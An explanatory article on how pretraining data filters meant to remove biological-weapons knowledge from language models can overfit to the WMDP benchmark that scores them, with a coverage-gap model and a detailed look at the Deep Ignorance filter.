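# Overfitting hazard data filters to the question sets used to score them

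## Hazard data filters and the questions that score them

A hazard filter removes text on dangerous subjects, such as making biological weapons, from a language model's training data before training starts, so that the model doesn't learn about them. To test a filter, developers usually give the trained model multiple-choice questions about the dangerous subject and compare its score with that of a similar model trained on unfiltered text, taking a lower score as evidence of a better filter.

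That comparison can mislead when the people who build the filter take its keywords, example documents, labels or settings from the same topics as the questions. The score then falls because the filter has removed the topics that the questions happen to cover, and closely related dangerous knowledge can stay in the model unnoticed. In statistics, overfitting means that a procedure fits the data used to tune it better than it fits what those data represent. Here the data are the questions, and they represent the hazard.

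### How a filter works

A language model is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a program goes through an enormous body of text split into short pieces called tokens. At each position, it adjusts the parameters so that the model gives more probability to the token that comes next. Storing some virology in the parameters makes the next word of a virology paper easier to predict, so facts build up there as a by-product of prediction. Developers later train the model to follow instructions and to refuse some requests, and this training mostly draws on what the model learned in pretraining.

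In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) argue for filtering data before training because knowledge that a model never picked up is harder to bring back. Users can get around refusals with cleverly worded prompts, and a few steps of further training often undo "unlearning", the attempt to strip knowledge out of a finished model. To show how thorough a filter may have to be, they cite GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019 trained on English documents, which acquired some basic French from short French phrases scattered through them.

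*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at Anthropic filtered pretraining data to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A classifier, a program that sorts items into classes, gives each document *d* a harmfulness score *s(d)*. The developer picks a threshold *t*, deletes every document that scores above *t*, and trains a model from scratch on the rest. Chen and colleagues added documents from a larger pool to replace those removed, so the filtered and unfiltered models were trained on the same number of examples and differed only in what those examples were about.

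A filter can score documents in many ways. Chen and colleagues tried a list of names of dangerous items, scoring each document by how densely the names occur in it, and a classifier that needs very little compute and looks only at single words and word pairs. They also tried a small language model trained on labelled examples, and a large one prompted with written rules about what counts as harmful. Another of their methods compares how well two language models predict a document, one of them trained heavily on harmful text. If that model does much better, the document probably resembles that text. Scorers can also be chained. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) used a blocklist followed by a classifier. Filters can also work below the level of the document, as Rathi and Radford's did when they hid single tokens and left the text around them.

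A lower threshold makes the filter delete more hazardous text but also more harmless text, so developers also test the model on things it ought to know. They often use MMLU, a large set of exam questions across dozens of school and university subjects. If a filter for biological hazards deletes too much, the model's knowledge of ordinary biology and chemistry suffers first.

According to Rathi and Radford, most frontier laboratories do some basic filtering of this kind. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues reviewed the developers who had publicly mentioned such filters and found that none gave precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, or how they judged the result. The public evidence therefore comes from a handful of studies, which use very few tests.

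### Testing the filter and testing the model

Developers can check a filter at two points. The first is before training, when they can run it on a classifier test set, a collection of documents already labelled as hazardous or harmless. They then measure recall, the share of hazardous documents that the filter flags, and precision, the share of flagged documents that are hazardous. Researchers often combine these into the F1 score, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) and reaches 1 only if both are perfect.

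After training, the developer can test the model with a set of questions, called the outcome benchmark. This test comes closer to measuring what matters, because a filter exists to change what the model knows. It also costs far more, because the developer has to train a model to question and a second one on unfiltered text for comparison. O'Brien and colleagues did all their pretraining runs under a $476,000 computing contract, and their models were much smaller than commercial ones.

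A filter that does well on test documents may not lower the trained model's score on hazard questions. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, a large prompted model did best on the classifier test set, with an F1 score of 0.96, and a small trained classifier came second with 0.94. When they used the two in sequence to filter real training data, the trained model's score on hazard questions rose slightly, but filtering with the small classifier alone lowered it. They suggest this happened because a language model wrote the test documents, and real web pages look different. Whatever the cause, the filters' F1 scores were a poor guide to how the trained model would do on the questions.

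The outcome benchmark can also be wrong, however, depending on which questions it uses. Rathi and Radford's largest model had 1.8 billion parameters, too few to show measurable dangerous abilities, so they filtered out medicine as a stand-in for weapons knowledge and tried to keep biology. They tested the models on medical exam questions, free-form answers to common health queries, and prediction of medical articles. Most other public work on hazard filters uses a single benchmark, WMDP.

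### What WMDP contains

Li, Pan and colleagues released the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) in March 2024 with their paper *The WMDP Benchmark*. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, at a cost of more than $200,000, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. Before that, the tests that governments and AI companies used for such hazards were mostly private, so outside researchers had no shared benchmark. O'Brien and colleagues say the biology part is widely used to judge safeguards.

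Every item is a question with four possible answers, one of them correct. A typical biology item is about which kind of viral vector (a virus adapted to carry genes into cells) works in both dividing and non-dividing cells, which is standard knowledge in gene therapy. Usually, a program compares the probabilities the model gives to the letters A, B, C and D and takes the highest as its answer. The score is accuracy, so blind guessing gets 25%. The *WMDP* version in Inspect Evals, an open-source collection of model tests, also uses accuracy.

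The Center for AI Safety's announcement, *The WMDP Benchmark*, reports 4,157 questions, but the current release has 3,668.

| Subject | First version | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 1,520 | 1,273 |
| Cybersecurity | 2,225 | 1,987 |
| Chemistry | 412 | 408 |
| All | 4,157 | 3,668 |

The team changed the question set on 23 April 2024. According to the project's notes, copied on Ecosyste.ms, it dropped some cybersecurity questions for being too long to process conveniently, and some biology questions for "insufficient dual-use potential", after comments from people at Google DeepMind and OpenAI. (Dual-use knowledge can serve both good and bad ends.) Viral vectors accounted for 117 of the net loss of 247 biology questions. So within about seven weeks specialists had partly revised what counted as a biological hazard. This shows that the topics in a hazard benchmark, and their weights,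 are judgements that other competent people might have made differently.

WMDP's questions are a proxy for dangerous knowledge because a public list of questions about how to build a weapon would help someone build one. Li and colleagues sorted knowledge into three levels: general science, which a model should keep; truly dangerous material, which they did not want to publish; and a band in between, which WMDP tests. Its questions concern precursors, neighbours and components of the dangerous knowledge. For instance, research that makes existing pathogens more transmissible is a precursor to designing new ones. In chemistry, the writers looked for neighbours, which are questions close to the boundary of what is sensitive. In cybersecurity, they looked for components, since building a cyberweapon requires knowing how to make its several parts. Experts then flagged anything they thought too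 sensitive, two further specialists reviewed each biology and chemistry question, and lawyers checked the set against US export rules.

The biology questions fall under six headings:

- dual-use virology
- bioweapons and bioterrorism, mostly the history of past programmes and attacks
- reverse genetics, which covers ways of reconstructing viruses from their genetic sequence
- enhanced potential pandemic pathogens, the research on transmissibility mentioned above
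- viral vector research
- expanding access, meaning knowledge that would make it easier to get hold of pathogens in spite of controls

Li and colleagues chose the biology questions in WMDP by considering the stages of a biological attack, from the first idea through design, building and testing to release. They concentrated on agents that spread from person to person. They deliberately left out some of the most dangerous knowledge because publishing it would be dangerous, and they write that an open benchmark cannot include every area of dual-use biology. On the release of pandemic agents, they added nothing beyond what the historical questions already covered.

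Coverage is also uneven within subjects. The cybersecurity part has 20 questions on reconnaissance and 182 on what an attacker does after breaking in, and the chemistry part has 127 on general knowledge and 15 on avoiding detection. Since the overall score is an average over questions, a topic counts in proportion to the number of questions about it, regardless of how much harm it could do.

### The forget and retain corpora

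Along with the questions, Li and colleagues released collections of text for research on unlearning. Unlearning methods need examples of the knowledge to remove from a model (the forget corpus) and the knowledge to preserve (the retain corpus).

An appendix to their paper describes how they made the biology pair, a forget corpus and a retain corpus of papers from PubMed, the US index of biomedical literature. The forget corpus "includes papers that were used to generate the WMDP-Bio questions". For the retain corpus, they sampled papers from across general biology, left out everything in the forget corpus, and used keywords to exclude the topics of the biosecurity questions. The benchmark therefore shaped both corpora, and the division between them partly follows the subject matter of its questions.

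O'Brien and colleagues count 24,453 papers in the forget corpus and 66,360 in the retain corpus. They note that Li and colleagues disclosed neither the exclusion keywords nor which question came from which paper, so an outsider cannot just remove the source papers. The source papers are probably a small minority. If each of the 1,273 questions came from a different paper, the source papers would make up about 5% of the forget corpus, and the rest would be papers on related topics. The corpus is therefore less closely tied to the questions than an answer key would be, but it is still a sample from the same literature. According to the *Deep Ignorance* blog post by EleutherAI, the research group behind O'Brien and colleagues' study, the forget papers are the distribution from which the questions came.

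Li and colleagues built the cybersecurity pair differently. They searched GitHub for terms they had matched to the benchmark's topics, such as "firmware extraction" and "network sniffing". A language model then rated each passage from 0 to 10 for how much practical offensive detail it contained, and they kept only passages rated 9 or higher. The resulting set has about a thousand entries, according to Hugging Face's *WMDP Benchmark* listing. For the retain side, they searched for harmless terms like "databases" and "operating systems". They did not attempt unlearning in chemistry, because they doubted that the benefit would outweigh the damage to general abilities.

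This was a reasonable design for their purpose. They wanted unlearning methods that work from a limited sample of a hazard, and they did not assume that a method would have access to the questions. They openly describe the forget corpus as a distribution "which approximates WMDP". But building a filter from a collection that approximates the test is risky if the filter will be scored on the same test.

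The WMDP paper also acknowledges the limits of its questions. Multiple-choice items can miss hazards that show up only in longer tasks, and a model may answer from memorised phrases without much understanding. A fixed set of questions goes out of date as threats change. The paper warns that "benchmarking on only WMDP may yield a false sense of model safety", so WMDP should be used alongside other tests.

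Elsewhere in the paper they are more confident. They argue that a model with a high score is not necessarily dangerous, since it may be unable to combine the pieces of knowledge, but that a model with a low score "likely" lacks the knowledge needed for misuse. They support this with a check on a private set of more hazardous questions. The inference is plausible for an unaltered model because tested and untested knowledge are usually correlated, just as someone who knows little about the precursors of a weapon seldom knows much about the weapon. A filter aimed at the tested knowledge can weaken that correlation.

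### Scores above chance

Raw accuracy is an awkward measure of how much knowledge a filter removed, because a model that knows nothing still gets a quarter of the answers right. Chen and colleagues therefore subtract chance from both scores and take the ratio:

**chance-corrected score = (filtered accuracy − chance) / (unfiltered accuracy − chance)**

A value of 1 means the filter changed nothing on these questions, and 0 means the filtered model does no better than guessing. In their main result, accuracy on WMDP questions fell 2.9 percentage points, from 33.7% to 30.8%. Chance is 25%, so the value is 5.8 / 8.7, or about 0.67, which gives their headline figure of a 33% reduction.

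The correction makes a large difference when starting accuracies differ. Li and colleagues applied their own unlearning method to Yi-34B, a bigger model, and its biology accuracy fell from 75.3% to 30.7%. The final accuracy is almost the same as in Chen and colleagues' experiment, but the chance-corrected score is 0.11 rather than 0.67 because Yi-34B started much further above chance.

If the unfiltered model scores not far above chance, the formula's denominator is small and ordinary sampling noise can change the ratio considerably. Chen and colleagues report each accuracy to within 0.4 points. If the two errors are independent, the ratio is 0.67, plus or minus roughly 0.06. The effect is real, but a difference of a few hundredths between two filters' ratios is probably noise.

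The other caution is that the 25% floor assumes random guessing, so it is too low if a model can use clues in the answer options. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions. If an unfiltered model gets 60% and a filtered one gets 46% by this trick alone, the formula gives 21 / 35 = 0.6. That result implies that most of the knowledge survived, though the filtered model may have none. This error makes a filter look worse than it is. To deal with it, O'Brien and colleagues picked out 868 questions that three other models had failed to guess from the answer options alone. Changing the floor still cannot correct for hazards that the questions don't cover.

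### How this differs from ordinary test contamination

Machine-learning researchers have long worried about contamination, which happens when test questions, or pages that contain their answers, end up in the training data. The model can then recite answers it should have had to work out, which makes its capability score too high. Researchers look for contamination by searching the training text for passages that match the test, or avoid it by choosing models trained before the test existed. O'Brien and colleagues took the second precaution with one of their three guessing models, whose developer gives a knowledge cutoff of December 2023, a few months before WMDP came out.

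When a hazard filter is overfitted to a test, it removes text on the test's topics, and the hazard score comes out too low. This makes the developer's results look better than they should, because a low score is good on a hazard test. Leaked questions do the same on a capability test, where a high score is good. On a hazard benchmark such as WMDP, however, leaked questions would make a model look more dangerous than it is, while a filter fitted to the benchmark would make it look safer. Both errors could affect the same model and partly cancel out.

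The usual remedy for contamination, deleting the text that matches the test questions and training again, does not work here either. A hazard filter overfits by deleting that matching text, and the more completely it does so, the fewer leaked questions a search of the training data will find. The search will find none whether the filter removed the whole hazard or only the part the questions cover.

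## How a score can fall further than the hazard

How badly a benchmark score can mislead about a hazard filter depends on how well the mix of questions matches the hazard and how evenly the filter works across topics. A small model quantifies the error.

### The coverage gap

Suppose that a hazard divides into topics. For each topic *t*, three numbers matter:

- *h_t* is the topic's importance, meaning its share of the whole hazard.
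- *b_t* is the share of the benchmark's questions that are about the topic.
- *f_t* is the fraction of the model's above-chance knowledge of the topic that the filter removes. It is 0 if the filtered model knows as much as the unfiltered one, and 1 if it can only guess.

The importances add up to 1, and so do the question shares. A benchmark score averages the *f_t* with the question shares as weights, but the developer wants the average weighted by importance. With Σ meaning "add up over all topics":

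**measured reduction = Σ b_t f_t**

**true reduction = Σ h_t f_t**

**coverage gap = measured reduction − true reduction = Σ (b_t − h_t) f_t**

If the unfiltered model scores equally well on every topic, the measured reduction equals 1 minus the chance-corrected score. Otherwise, the topics on which it scores highest count more toward the reduction, because its score can fall further on them.

The gap between the fall in score and the fall in hazard is zero if each topic's share of the questions matches its importance, or if the filter removes the same fraction of every topic, since any set of weights then gives the same average. It can also be zero by chance if errors on different topics cancel. The gap is positive, meaning the score falls further, when the filter works best on topics with more questions than their importance warrants, and negative when it works best on topics with too few.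 Designing a filter around the benchmark's topics is likely to make the gap positive.

In a hypothetical example, four topics, A to D, are equally important, and a filter is built mainly around A and B. The unfiltered model scores 65% on each topic and chance is 25%, so filtering can lower each score by 40 points before it reaches chance.

| Topic | Importance *h* | Share of questions *b* | Fraction removed *f* | Accuracy after filtering |
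|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 29% |
| B | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 33% |
| C | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 57% |
| D | 0.25 | 0 | 0.1 | 61% |

The measured reduction is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 + 0 × 0.1 = 0.79, and the true reduction is 0.25 × (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.2 + 0.1) = 0.50, so the coverage gap is 29 percentage points. In raw accuracy, the filtered model gets 33.4% on the benchmark, not far above guessing, but it would get 45% on a test that weighted the topics by importance. The model has kept nine-tenths of the adjacent hazardous knowledge in topic D, which the benchmark doesn't test.

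The gap can also put two filters in the wrong order. A second filter that removes 60% of the knowledge of every topic would have no coverage gap and would remove more of the hazard than the first filter (60% against 50%). Yet the model trained with it would score 41% on the benchmark, almost eight points higher than the 33.4% with the first filter, so a developer who went by the score would pick the wrong filter. This is a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes unreliable once people aim at it. A third filter with the first one's strengths reversed, removing 10%, 20%, 80% and 90% of the four topics, would also remove half of the hazard, but its measured reduction would be only 21%.

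### Question shares in real benchmarks

In the current biology part of WMDP, according to Li and colleagues, dual-use virology, enhanced pandemic pathogens and viral vectors each make up about 18% of the questions, expanding access makes up 11%, and past weapons programmes and reverse genetics make up the other 35%. In the first version, viral vectors made up 23%. If the unfiltered model knew all the topics equally well, a filter that erased all knowledge of viral vectors and nothing else would have produced a measured reduction of about 23% before the April 2024 revision and about 18% after it, even though the model was the same. Almost no questions are specifically about the release of pandemic agents, though that topic surely has some importance.

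Psychologists say a test has construct validity if its score is good evidence about what it is supposed to measure. Part of this is content validity, which requires the test items to represent all the important aspects of what is being measured. A hazard benchmark has poor content validity if the share of questions on each topic is far from that topic's importance, however good each question is. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 12.3% took all their items from readily available datasets. Only 17.1% drew any of their items at random from a defined set of possible tasks. WMDP's writers chose their topics more deliberately than by using whatever data was available.

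Uneven coverage is normal in benchmarks of every kind. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025) compares ten benchmarks against a long list of concepts extracted from a language model's internals. Most concepts had little coverage, and a few with heavy coverage dominated the average score. One of the ten best-covered concepts was discussion of English Premier League football, especially the Manchester teams.

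Changing the mix of topics can change which model scores higher. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) compares 15 models on questions sorted by subject. It found that 29.5% of model pairs swapped places between science questions and questions on art and sports. Even pairs with nearly equal overall scores, a median of 1.24 points apart, typically differed by 4.7 points within a subject. Filtered models should be more prone to this than ordinary ones, because filtering deliberately reduces a model's knowledge of some subjects.

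### Fitting the questions and fitting the topics

A filter can overfit to the particular questions in a benchmark or to the topics they cover. Testing it with new questions on the same topics reveals only overfitting to the original questions.

If a filter deletes the papers from which the questions came, the model may fail those questions and still know plenty about the same topics from other papers. Suppose that, in the example, the figures of 90% and 80% for A and B apply only to the benchmark questions, and the filter removes just 60% and 50% of the knowledge of those topics in general. The benchmark score is still 33.4%, but fresh questions on the same topics, in the same proportions, would give 44.2%. The measured reduction would then be 52% instead of 79%, so the developer would have found an error of 27 points. A coverage gap of 17 points would remain, because the true reduction in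 this version is only 35%.

The original filter really did remove 90% of the model's knowledge of A and 80% of its knowledge of B. A thousand new questions, with half about A, 40% about B and 10% about C, would again give an expected score of 33.4%, with about three points of sampling error either way. Ten thousand questions would cut the sampling error to about one point, but would not bring the expected score closer to 45%, because they would repeat the same *b_t* and still leave out D. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in model evaluation, makes the general point that a benchmark can give the same score every time and still systematically cover too little of what it is meant to measure.

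The clearest measurements of the two effects come from older work on ordinary benchmarks. In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) studied SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages on which researchers had competed since 2016. They split the difference between a model's scores on an old and a new test into three parts: an adaptivity gap from fitting the old test's questions, a distribution gap from moving to a different kind of material, and sampling error in the new test. To measure these, they collected four new sets of questions from crowdworkers, using nearly the original procedure, on passages from Wikipedia, the *New York Times*, Reddit and Amazon reviews. They then ran more than 100 existing models on the new questions.

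On the new Wikipedia questions, the models' scores differed from their old ones by 1.5 points on average, and the models with the highest old scores kept their lead. Miller and colleagues found no evidence of an adaptivity gap, even after years of competition on the same test. Scores changed more when the passages came from other sources, dropping by an average of 3.8 points on the newspaper articles, 14.0 on the Reddit posts and 17.4 on the Amazon reviews. Human scores fell by at most 3 points, so the new questions can't have been much harder in themselves. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) reports a similar result for image recognition. Accuracy was lower on a new test set, but each point gained on the old test came with a gain of more than a point on the new one, so there was no sign that years of competition had led models to overfit to the old test.

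The comparison with hazard filters is loose. SQuAD's competitors wanted high scores, while hazard filters are meant to lower them, and SQuAD's models were given the relevant passage. The competitors also never saw the official test questions, whereas WMDP's questions are public and its forget corpus includes papers that the questions came from. Fitting the questions could therefore be a bigger problem for hazard filters than it was for SQuAD. Still, a developer who checks a filter only with more questions of the same kind is testing for this problem, which was small in these studies, and not for the larger error they found.

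Testing a filter on a held-back part of the benchmark has the same limitation. Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, trained a classifier on half of the WMDP questions and half of a set of harmless exam questions to tell the two apart, then used it to screen the questions put to a model. The model's accuracy on the biology questions was 32.8% over the whole set and 31.7% over the half that the classifier had not seen, so the classifier had not merely memorised the questions it was trained on. But splitting one question set leaves roughly the same topics in both halves, so the result doesn't show how the classifier would handle a dangerous question on a topic that WMDP omits.

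Much the same is true of Li and colleagues' private check. They had withdrawn 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish, and two models scored about as well on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning. This is good evidence that the effect of unlearning carries over from milder questions to more dangerous ones. But the 122 questions were written as part of the same effort as the public ones, so they probably cover the same topics.

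### What the formula leaves out

The formula takes *f_t* as given, but counting deleted documents may overestimate it, because a model can infer some of the missing information from what remains. In one experiment, *Connecting the Dots* (2024) further trained a language model only on the distances between an unnamed city and various known cities. The model could then identify the city as Paris and use that fact to answer other questions. In the same way, a filter could delete every document about topic D but leave enough information in the documents about C for the model to reconstruct part of what was deleted. Rathi and Radford also note that some text improves an ability without containing any of the knowledge that their classifier looks for. If the benchmark included questions about D, they would detect such knowledge in the finished model.

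Topics also share facts. For instance, methods for growing viruses in the laboratory matter to most of WMDP's biology headings. If deleting text about A removes facts that D depends on, *f* rises for D as well as for A, and the gap is smaller than it would be for separate topics. Documents about D can also preserve facts that the questions about A test, so that the score falls less than expected from the deletions. Experiments could measure how strong these links are, for example by removing text about one family of viruses and testing the model on related families.

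*h_t* is the hardest number to settle because specialists disagree about which topics are most dangerous and can't always argue about it in public. In the example, giving the four topics importances of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 produces a true reduction of 65% and a gap of 14 points, while reversing the order produces 35% and 44 points. Averaging may also be the wrong way to combine topics. If an attacker needs all four, losing A might be enough to stop them, but if any one is enough, the relevant figure is the 10% removed from D.

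Separate scores for each topic would help, and Bean and colleagues recommend them for any benchmark that measures something with several components. Readers could then weight the topics themselves. A reader who thought the four topics equally important, and saw the scores for A, B and C, could tell that 79% was too high without knowing anything about D, because the true reduction would be only 72.5% even if the filter had removed D completely.

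### Why a very broad filter shrinks the gap

A poor mix of questions does little harm if the filter works about equally well on every topic. Let *m* be the share of questions that would have to move to other topics for the question shares to match the importances. (It is half the sum of the differences between *b_t* and *h_t*, ignoring their signs.) The gap can then be no larger than *m* times the spread between the largest and smallest *f_t*:

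**size of coverage gap ≤ m × (largest f_t − smallest f_t)**

In the example, *m* is 0.4 and the spread is 0.8, so the gap can't exceed 32 points, and it is 29. Suppose a much broader filter removes 95% of A and B and 85% of C and D. The benchmark is as lopsided as before, but the measured reduction is 94% and the true reduction is 90%, so the gap falls to four points.

The filter also has to cover the topics that the benchmark neglects. If a classifier detects only A and B, lowering its threshold may delete more harmless text that resembles those topics and still miss D.

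A broad filter also deletes useful text. O'Brien and colleagues chose to delete too much rather than too little. Their stronger filter removed every document that contained at least two blocklist terms. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the main part of training and 9.36% in a shorter final stage richer in scientific and instructional text. A weaker version used a classifier to review the flagged documents in the final stage, and removed only 4.96% of that stage's documents. The classifier therefore judged almost half of the flagged documents in that stage to be harmless, but the stronger filter deleted them too.

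Rathi and Radford tested a wider range of filtering. They trained a series of models with 521 million parameters, filtering out between 3% and 50% of all tokens, and measured how well each model predicted biology text and medical text, which stood in for the hazard. For the same loss in medicine, hiding single tokens harmed biology less than deleting whole documents did, since a long harmless document may contain only a short passage that the filter targets. In their largest models, token filtering slightly lowered scores on exam questions in biology, which is closely related to medicine, and had no effect on other sciences.

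Developers can easily miss this kind of loss. O'Brien and colleagues found no damage to general abilities, but their checks excluded the virology and medical genetics exams because those subjects overlap too much with WMDP's topics. The checks would not reveal whether a filter had removed a good deal of ordinary virology along with the hazard.

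## Seed documents, keywords and labels taken from the benchmark

The best-documented hazard filter is also the clearest case of a filter built with material from the benchmark used to score it. O'Brien and colleagues published it in August 2025, and a revised version appeared as a conference paper in 2026. They wanted to know whether a model that had never learned about biological threats would still lack that knowledge after someone with full access tried to teach it. To build the filter, they used documents from WMDP's forget corpus as examples of the text to remove, then judged the result with WMDP's biology questions.

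WMDP material came in at nearly every step:

| Step | What the team used | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Finding keywords | 15,231 papers | Forget corpus |
| Choosing which keywords to keep | A frequency ratio with a cut-off of 0.4 | Forget papers compared with general biology papers |
| Training a classifier | 198,184 labelled documents | Mostly the WMDP corpora and rewrites of their papers, plus web pages that the keywords had flagged |
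| Checking the filter | 30,330 labelled documents | The same mixture |
| Testing the model | 868 and 1,076 questions | WMDP's biology questions |
| Trying to teach the model the missing knowledge | About 150 million tokens, used twice | Forget corpus |

### From papers to a blocklist

The team split the forget papers into 15,231 for building the filter, 2,444 for choosing its settings (the validation set) and 2,444 for testing it. These add up to 20,119, about 4,300 fewer than the 24,453 papers the team reports in the corpus.

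They gave each of the 15,231 papers to Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta, and asked it to list the specialised scientific terms. They told it to choose terms that rarely appear outside scientific writing and to exclude words that the COVID-19 pandemic had made common, such as "lockdown". In a second pass, the same model judged separately whether each term was relevant to biological risk. The published prompt omits the criteria for that decision.

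The third step compared how often each term occurred in forget papers and in general biology papers. A term stayed on the list only if at least 40% of its occurrences across the two corpora were in forget papers. The team chose this cut-off after trying several on the validation set, and 6,178 terms remained.

The 40% cut-off is stricter than it sounds, because the training data held nearly four times as many expert-labelled harmless papers (59,041) as forget papers. If the team counted papers without adjusting for this, a term equally common in both groups would have only about 20% of its occurrences in forget papers. To reach 40%, its rate per paper would have to be about 2.6 times as high in forget papers as in harmless ones.

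The ratio picks out terms that distinguish one corpus from the other, which are not necessarily the dangerous ones. A term found in 30 forget papers and 60 general biology papers scores 33% and drops off the list, however dangerous its subject.

The blocklist therefore depends on the forget corpus, because a term gets onto the list only if it occurs in a forget paper and stays only if it is much rarer in the rest of biology. The list can still catch documents about a hazard that WMDP leaves out, but only if they use vocabulary that the hazard shares with WMDP's topics.

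Much of the vocabulary is shared. O'Brien and colleagues print a random sample of 100 terms, which includes "bioinformatics", "memory b cells", "vertebrate cells" and "taq dna polymerase", an enzyme widely used in laboratories to copy DNA. Other terms are much closer to one of WMDP's headings, including three names for variants of adeno-associated virus, one of the most common viral vectors in gene therapy.

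### The classifier and its labels

The strong filter relies on the blocklist alone, while the weak filter adds a classifier in the final stage of training. The classifier is a version of ModernBERT-Large, a small language model suited to sorting text, which the team trained on these documents:

| Source | Labelled hazardous | Labelled harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Papers and other texts with WMDP labels | 15,231 | 59,041 |
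| Rewrites of papers | 45,801 | 18,575 |
| Web pages labelled by Llama | 6,485 | 53,051 |
| All | 67,517 | 130,667 |

Nine out of ten hazardous examples are forget papers or rewrites of them. The team made the rewrites because the WMDP corpora are almost all scientific papers, while the same knowledge can appear online in lectures, news articles or exams. A smaller Llama model rewrote each forget paper as a lecture, an article and a multiple-choice exam, which kept the topic but changed the form. The exams may even have brought the examples closer to the benchmark, since WMDP's experts also wrote multiple-choice questions from papers in this corpus.

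The web pages add variety and are the part of the training data least tied to WMDP, but the team drew them from pages that the blocklist had already flagged. The team also adjusted Llama's labelling prompt until its labels closely matched the validation set, which came largely from the WMDP corpora. The web data therefore depends on WMDP for both the choice of pages to label and the meaning of the labels.

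The classifier receives only documents that the blocklist has flagged, so it can return a document to the training data but can't remove one that the blocklist let through. Better labels for the classifier therefore save harmless text from deletion, but they can't extend the filter to a hazard whose documents contain fewer than two of the blocklist's 6,178 terms.

### What "harmless" meant

The benchmark also influences the filter, less obviously, through the examples of harmless text. Many of these come from the retain corpus, from which WMDP's creators had used keywords to remove text on the topics of their biosecurity questions. An early version of the WMDP paper by Li and colleagues equates those topics with the benchmark's category headings, but a paper can be hazardous without falling under any of them.

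The keyword search might well miss a hypothetical paper on a disease that could ruin a staple crop, because WMDP concentrates on agents that spread from person to person. The paper would then enter the retain corpus as general biology, and anyone who built a filter from the corpus would receive it with an expert label that in effect marked it as safe to keep.

With that label, the paper would push its own terms below the 0.4 cut-off in the frequency comparison. In the classifier's training, it would serve as an example of text to keep. Flagging it would count as a mistake when the team measured precision, so working to improve precision would steer the filter away from crop diseases.

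For the weak filter, O'Brien and colleagues replaced the documents they deleted from the final stage with others that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had passed, to keep the amount of scientific text roughly constant. If the classifier wrongly passed papers on some untested hazard, those papers could make up a larger share of the training data than before filtering.

Nobody has published a count of the retain papers that deal with untested hazards. The number may be small, since most general biology is harmless. If it were 1% of the 66,360 retain papers, there would be about 660, very few compared with the classifier's 130,667 harmless examples. But they might be nearly all the examples it had on those topics. The classifier could still have flagged them because they resemble forget papers. Mislabelled papers make a filter more likely to keep untested hazards, but how much more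 likely is unknown.

The team used WMDP's cybersecurity corpus, which contains detailed text about offensive hacking, as examples of "harmless" text to keep. This was reasonable because they were building a filter for biology, but in a cybersecurity filter the same passages would have carried the opposite label. The classifier's negative label means only that a text is not the target of this filter, and that may be all it means when the text describes a biological hazard outside WMDP's topics.

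### Separate documents on the same topics

The team used separate documents to build, adjust and test the filter. They put all the rewrites of a paper in the same group as the original. Otherwise, the classifier could have been trained on a paper and then tested on a lecture version of it.

Splitting by document still leaves the same topics in every group. Suppose 4,000 of the 20,119 forget papers concern one family of viruses. A random split would put about 3,000 of them in the training group and nearly 500 in each of the other groups. The test would then measure how well a filter with keywords drawn from the 3,000 training papers recognises other papers about the same family. To find out how the filter handles an unfamiliar topic, the team would have had to withhold every paper on one topic, build the keyword list from the rest, and count how many of the withheld papers the list caught.

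On the test papers and their rewrites, the blocklist had 98% recall and 58% precision. When the team added the web pages labelled by Llama, recall stayed at 98% and precision fell to 44%. The team concludes that the filter probably removes the vast majority of documents containing proxy knowledge.

The recall figure is weaker evidence than it looks. The prompts for the lectures and articles required the rewriting model to keep all technical terminology, so a rewrite of a paper with several blocklist terms would nearly always contain them too, and the change of format did little to test the filter.

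The web pages can't be used to measure what the blocklist misses either. The blocklist had flagged every one of them before Llama labelled it, so a dangerous page with no blocklist terms could not have appeared in either test set. The published percentages support this. They imply that the larger test set has about 1,027 more correct flags and about 6,636 more false ones than the smaller set, which closely matches the larger set's 1,027 web pages labelled hazardous and 6,637 labelled harmless.

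The web pages are a better guide to the blocklist's precision. Across the three groups, Llama labelled about 75,000 web pages that the blocklist had flagged and judged 8,538 of them, or 11%, hazardous. The 44% figure is higher because most of the hazardous documents in the test set are forget papers and rewrites, which are far more common there than on the web.

### Why the questions could not be kept apart

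Some of WMDP's questions came from forget papers, so the filter's keywords may have come from the same papers that contain the answers. In principle, the team could have avoided this by setting aside the source papers for some questions, building the filter from the remaining papers, and scoring the model only on those questions. However, no public record shows which paper each question came from.

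If every question comes from a forget paper, and the source papers were split between the groups in the same proportions as the other forget papers, then about 960 of the 1,273 questions have a source among the papers that supplied keywords, and about 155 have a source in the test group.

A record of the links would therefore have allowed a separate score on those 155 questions, with a sampling error of about four percentage points. A large difference between that score and the score on the other questions would have shown that the filter was fitted to individual papers. But comparing parts of a single question set could not have revealed a coverage gap.

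### What the filter did to the models

The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, enough for the unfiltered model to score above 50% on the full set of WMDP biology questions. For the final stage of training, they chose a mixture with extra scientific text, partly so that the unfiltered model would do well on WMDP. Without that text, a filter would have had little knowledge to remove. The extra text covered science in general, so it probably did not favour WMDP's topics much over other biological hazards.

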